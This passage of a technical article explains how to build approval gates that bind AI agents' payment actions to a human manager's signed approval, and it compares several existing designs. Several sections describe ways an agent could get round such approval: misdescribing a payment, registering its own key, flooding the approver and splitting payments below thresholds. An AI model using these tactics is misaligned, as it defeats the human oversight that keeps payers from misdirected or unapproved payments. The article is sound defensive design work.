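slot 1:       Issued
key:          none yet
attempts:     none
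receipt:      none
```

The signature covers the whole fixed part. If it covered only the call, someone could extend the expiry or delete a condition without invalidating the signature. The card should also show the conditions and limits, so that the manager sees all the terms they are signing.

The record can be shorter. UT Austin's example has only five fields (digest, approver, time of issue, expiry and nonce) because the digest covers the action, including its recipients and conditions.

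Fatmi's gate also ties each approval to a policy version and a digest of the system's state. In Fatmi's own tests, none of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy succeeded. But the gate identifies repeats only by the action's digest, so a second, identical instalment that the manager wanted would apparently get the first one's decision. The record above avoids this by giving each approval its own number and a limit on executions.

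### The gate's checks in order

When the agent asks to go ahead with approval 77, the gate takes these steps:

1. Load the stored action and its record, and use this one copy in every later step.
2. Verify the approver's signature, and check that the approval is still within its time limit and that nobody has withdrawn it.
3. Compute the digest of the stored call and compare it with the signed digest. Compare the agent, session, task and policy version with what the gate observes.
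4. Look up the supplier's account and the route again, and compare both with the record.
5. Check the conditions on invoice 1042 and reserve it with a conditional write, which marks it "payment in progress, approval 77" only if it is still at version 17.
6. Claim the slot in one indivisible step, and save an idempotency key with it.
7. Send the call to the bank with that key.
8. Save the bank's receipt, or record the outcome as unknown.

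If any of the first six steps fails, the gate sends nothing. UT Austin recommends that a blocked program return the reason, the state it found and a new request ready for approval. The program should never treat an approver's absence as approval.

### Why the order matters

The signature check comes before the lookups and the reservation because otherwise anyone able to submit a forged record could lock the company's open invoices.

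The gate runs the lookups late because their results go out of date. It checks the account before it reserves the invoice, so a failed lookup doesn't leave the invoice locked.

The claim comes after the checks so that a refusal doesn't use up the approval. If the supplier database is down for a minute, the gate can try again without going back to the manager. *SUDP* uses the opposite order. Its custodian uses up a random token before checking the expiry, the service that will carry out the operation and the signature, so the token stays used even if a check fails. This is simpler, but the approver has to sign again after an accidental failure. Neither order lets a changed call through, because the signature covers the operation.

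Since the lookups take time, the claim should check again whether the approval has expired or been withdrawn. It changes the slot to Prepared only if the slot is still Issued and the approval is still valid. If either condition fails, the claim fails and the gate releases the invoice.

The gate must save the claim and the key before it sends the call, and it must stop if it can't save them. TYPO3 describes software that logged a warning and continued when it failed to save an approval, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it. In a payment gate, the same mistake could cause a double payment, because the slot would still appear unused after a restart.

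A crash between steps 6 and 7 leaves a Prepared slot even though no request was sent. The gate can't tell this from a lost reply, so in both cases it sends the call with the saved key.

### What each check leaves open

| Failure | Field to bind | Check at execution | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Digest of the complete call | The stored call has the signed digest | The bank interprets a field differently from the gate |
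| Wrongly described action | Digest of the card, which trusted code builds from the call | None; the card has to be right before the manager decides | The manager misreads an accurate card |
| Substitution of the destination or route | Account number, agent, interface and service | Look them up again and compare | The supplier's record was already wrong, or a route bypasses the gate |
| Stale approval | Conditions and invoice version | Check and reserve in one conditional write | The change is not yet in the company's records |
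| Effects beyond the approved call | List of permitted effects | Restrict the login, and inspect changes before they become permanent if the service allows it | The bank makes an extra change that nobody can undo |
| Replay | Approval number and number of executions | Claim one slot in one indivisible step | Someone restores an old ledger, or the manager confirms twice by mistake |
| Reuse for a different action | Digest, company, agent, session, task and policy version | Compare each with the request | A standing grant is broader than the manager intended |
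| Blind retry | Idempotency key for the slot | Send every attempt with the same key | The bank doesn't honour the key, so the outcome may stay unknown |

The second row is the only one where the gate can do nothing at execution. The permitted effects are also hard to enforce at a bank, because the bank may not let the gate inspect a payment before it goes through.

### Invoice 1042 with and without a timeout

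Suppose the manager approves the payment at 14:00 and the agent returns with approval 77 at 14:05. The signature is valid and the digests match. Supplier 88 still has the account ending in 4417, and invoice 1042 is still open and unpaid, with the amount still 500 dollars. The gate reserves the invoice, which moves it to version 18, and changes the slot to Prepared. The bank pays and returns a receipt. The gate checks that the receipt matches the key, the amount and the account, then marks the slot as Committed and the invoice as paid.

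UT Austin's list of receipt fields includes the approval and its nonce, the conditions the program rechecked, the outside service's own identifiers, and the predicted and observed effects. With these, an auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what happened. If the agent presents approval 77 again, the gate returns the saved receipt and sends nothing.

Now suppose the bank pays but its reply is lost:

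| Time | What happens | Slot | Requests sent | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:00 | The gate claims the slot and saves the key | Prepared | 0 | 0 |
| 14:05:01 | The gate sends the call, and the bank pays | Prepared | 1 | 500 dollars |
| 14:05:31 | The gate times out and records the outcome as unknown | Prepared | 1 | 500 dollars |
| 14:05:40 | The gate sends the same call with the same key | Prepared | 2 | 500 dollars |
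| 14:05:41 | The bank recognises the key and returns the first receipt | Committed | 2 | 500 dollars |

The gate can send the bank a second request for the same payment without a new approval, because a single-use approval limits executions rather than requests. The claim uses up the one permitted execution, and the key ties every later request to it.

Before it resends the call, the gate checks that the approval is still valid and that approval 77 still holds the reservation. It must also compare the invoice with version 18, because against version 17 its own reservation would look like an outside change and stop the recovery. If the approval has expired, the gate can look up the result but can't resend the call. If the bank doesn't honour keys, the gate follows the rule for unknown outcomes and may have to stop.

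### The Agent Step-Up gateway

Agent Step-Up, a gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, is the closest existing system to this design. The agent has only a session token. When it submits a call, the gateway's policy allows the call, denies it or requires approval. A call that needs approval stays in the gateway, and the agent receives neither the card's text nor the signing challenge.

The manager's phone loads the card directly from the gateway and signs the challenge with a passkey. The gateway verifies the signature, checks that the signing page came from the right web address and stores the result as a receipt. When the agent asks again, the gateway uses up the approval and runs the stored call. A user can register a first passkey only with a one-time link, which the operator sends outside the agent's channels.

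The protocol has no rule for what to do if the outside service's reply is lost after the gateway has consumed the approval. It also doesn't recheck business facts such as the status of an invoice. The combined gate adds both the rule and the recheck.

Kodathala and colleagues analysed the protocol in Tamarin for an unlimited number of sessions. The modelled agent chooses every call, sees everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message. The analysis has 53 lemmas, which are statements that Tamarin either proves or refutes by finding an attack. They cover seven models, including weaker designs. All 53 gave the expected result, but for many lemmas about the weaker designs that result was an attack rather than a proof of safety.

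The main safety results depend on three hypotheses. The researchers removed each in turn, and Tamarin found the corresponding attack:

| Hypothesis | Failure that returns without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The approver decides from the card's trusted fields | The agent describes a payment to an attacker as a small payment to Alice, and the approver agrees | The signature covers the real payment |
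| Only the device's owner can register a user's first key | The agent registers its own key and approves its own calls | Each approval still runs at most once |
| The page shows the card that matches the challenge | The page shows one payment and obtains a signature for another | The signature proves what the phone signed |

In another variant, the phone and the gateway shared one secret key. The approver's agreement still bound the payment, but an outside auditor could no longer tell whether the phone or the gateway had produced the approval. The model leaves out expiry times, so the proof doesn't cover them.

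The gateway added about seven milliseconds to handle a call and verify its signature. A policy decision took 0.036 milliseconds, and checking a stored receipt took 0.144 milliseconds. The combined gate would be slower because it also queries the accounts system and writes to a ledger, but most of the delay would still come from waiting for people.

In the trials, the phone itself added no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own machine. But Kodathala and colleagues note that no experiment compromised the machine's display, and they argue that a phone is worth using when an attacker might compromise it or when the company must later prove the approval to someone else. They haven't tested whether people read a card more carefully on a separate device.

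### How real designs compare

ADR 0030 is the approval design in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes as an open-source project for enforcing policy around agents' tool calls. The next table compares ADR 0030, as described by Kodathala and colleagues, with three other designs.

| Check | Microsoft's design | AP2 | *SUDP* | Agent Step-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
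| What the approval fixes | The whole action | The merchant's signed order and its payment | The operation, its recipient, expiry and number of uses | The whole call |
| Signature by the approver | No | Yes, on the purchase or on limits for the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Who displays the action | The host application | A trusted screen that uses no language model | The approver's trusted device | The gateway, on the approver's phone |
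| What limits repeated use | The approval is used up at execution | The agent must wait for a rejection before trying again | A single-use token and an execution budget | The approval is used up in one indivisible step |

Microsoft's was the strongest outside design in the attack tests, but it leaves more to the developer. The host application has to build the card and keep the approval out of the agent's reach. The approver doesn't sign the action, so an auditor has to trust the system's own log.

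In AP2, the merchant first signs the order. The user's checkout mandate and payment mandate both contain a digest of that order, so permission to pay for one order can't be used for another. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's full response and its signature. If the supplier signed invoice 1042 in this way, it could compare the mandate with the latest version of the invoice before taking the money. The company's own gate can't catch a revision that hasn't been entered in the company's accounts, but the supplier's check would.

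AP2 is weaker when a reply is lost. An agent that buys on its own under limits set by the user must not present a new mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. This prevents a second purchase, but an agent that receives no reply cannot try again. The rule also depends on the agent obeying it, although AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. The merchant or payment firm therefore needs its own record of used mandates.

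*SUDP* protects the bank login better than the other designs. The custodian stores the login in encrypted form, and the approver's grant supplies the key that unlocks it, so neither the agent nor someone who steals the stored data can use the login on their own. One signature can also cover an ordered list of operations, so a manager could approve ten invoices at once, with each payee and amount fixed. However, the custodian doesn't check whether an invoice is still open.

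Kodathala and colleagues tested twelve kinds of attack on these approval paths, but not on SUDP. None involved a cancelled invoice or a lost reply, so a good result is little evidence that a path handles stale approvals or retries correctly.

### Floods of requests

Binding can't stop an agent from asking repeatedly until the approver makes a mistake. In the scripted test by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Without limits, the attack always succeeded against a simulated approver that sometimes missed a change. With limits, it succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials, depending on the setting. Each setting had only 20 trials, and the 95 per cent interval for the default setting ran from 39 to 78 per cent.

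The default settings allow at most one waiting card and six calls per minute per session, and three waiting cards per user. They also merge identical requests and lock out a requester after three refusals. The paper's table of attacks marks flooding as blocked, but this seems to mean only that the limits take effect, since the attacker often still gets an approval in the trials.

A simple calculation shows why limits help only so much. If the approver misses a harmful request with probability $p$, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one mistake in $n$ requests is

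$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.2$, one of the error rates the researchers assumed, at least one of 30 requests will almost certainly succeed, and the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 49 per cent. A better card that cut $p$ to 0.05 would reduce the chance for three requests to 14 per cent. Once a limit is in place, making each card easier to judge may therefore be more useful than tightening the limit further.

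A faulty or hostile agent can get itself locked out and leave genuine invoices unpaid, so the company needs another way to pay them.

Most software has no such limits. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven runtimes, and none capped the number of waiting approvals. Five of them let a single model response create 20 waiting requests, and Microsoft's design accepted 50 because it leaves rate limits to the host application.

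### Large payments in small pieces

An agent can also avoid approval by keeping each action below the amount that requires it. In the scripted test, the agent moved 500 dollars to a known payee in ten payments of 50 dollars. Only a limit on the running total could stop this. Agent Step-Up's default limit is five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, counted across all of a user's sessions.

Under that rule, an agent could still send nearly 1,200 dollars an hour without asking by moving just under 200 dollars every ten minutes, provided that no other rule applied. A company should therefore add daily and monthly limits. It should also set limits for each bank account and payee, because a per-user limit doesn't cap the combined payments when two employees' agents pay the same account.

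### Actions that policy allows without asking

The approval record can't help with an action that never needs approval, such as the web-page requests and the falsely justified memory change that got through in the Agent Step-Up trials.

Requiring approval for everything isn't clearly better, because people tire of prompts. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this by making each prompt in a session raise the chance that the approver would accept the next one:

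| When the system asks | Sessions with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

Actions that no longer needed approval account for 25 of the 31 percentage points in the last row. The ranking of the policies depends on how quickly approvers tire, which the researchers assumed.

UT Austin suggests deciding what approval an action needs by how serious it is and how easily someone can reverse it. Reading files needs no approval, sending email needs exact approval from a person, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. By this standard, paying invoice 1042 needs the manager's approval, even though 500 dollars may be a small sum for the company.

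Payments below the approval threshold should still go through the gate, because even a 20-dollar payment can go to the wrong account or go out twice. These payments have no manager's signature to verify, but the gate can check the account and the invoice, attach a stable key and save the receipt.
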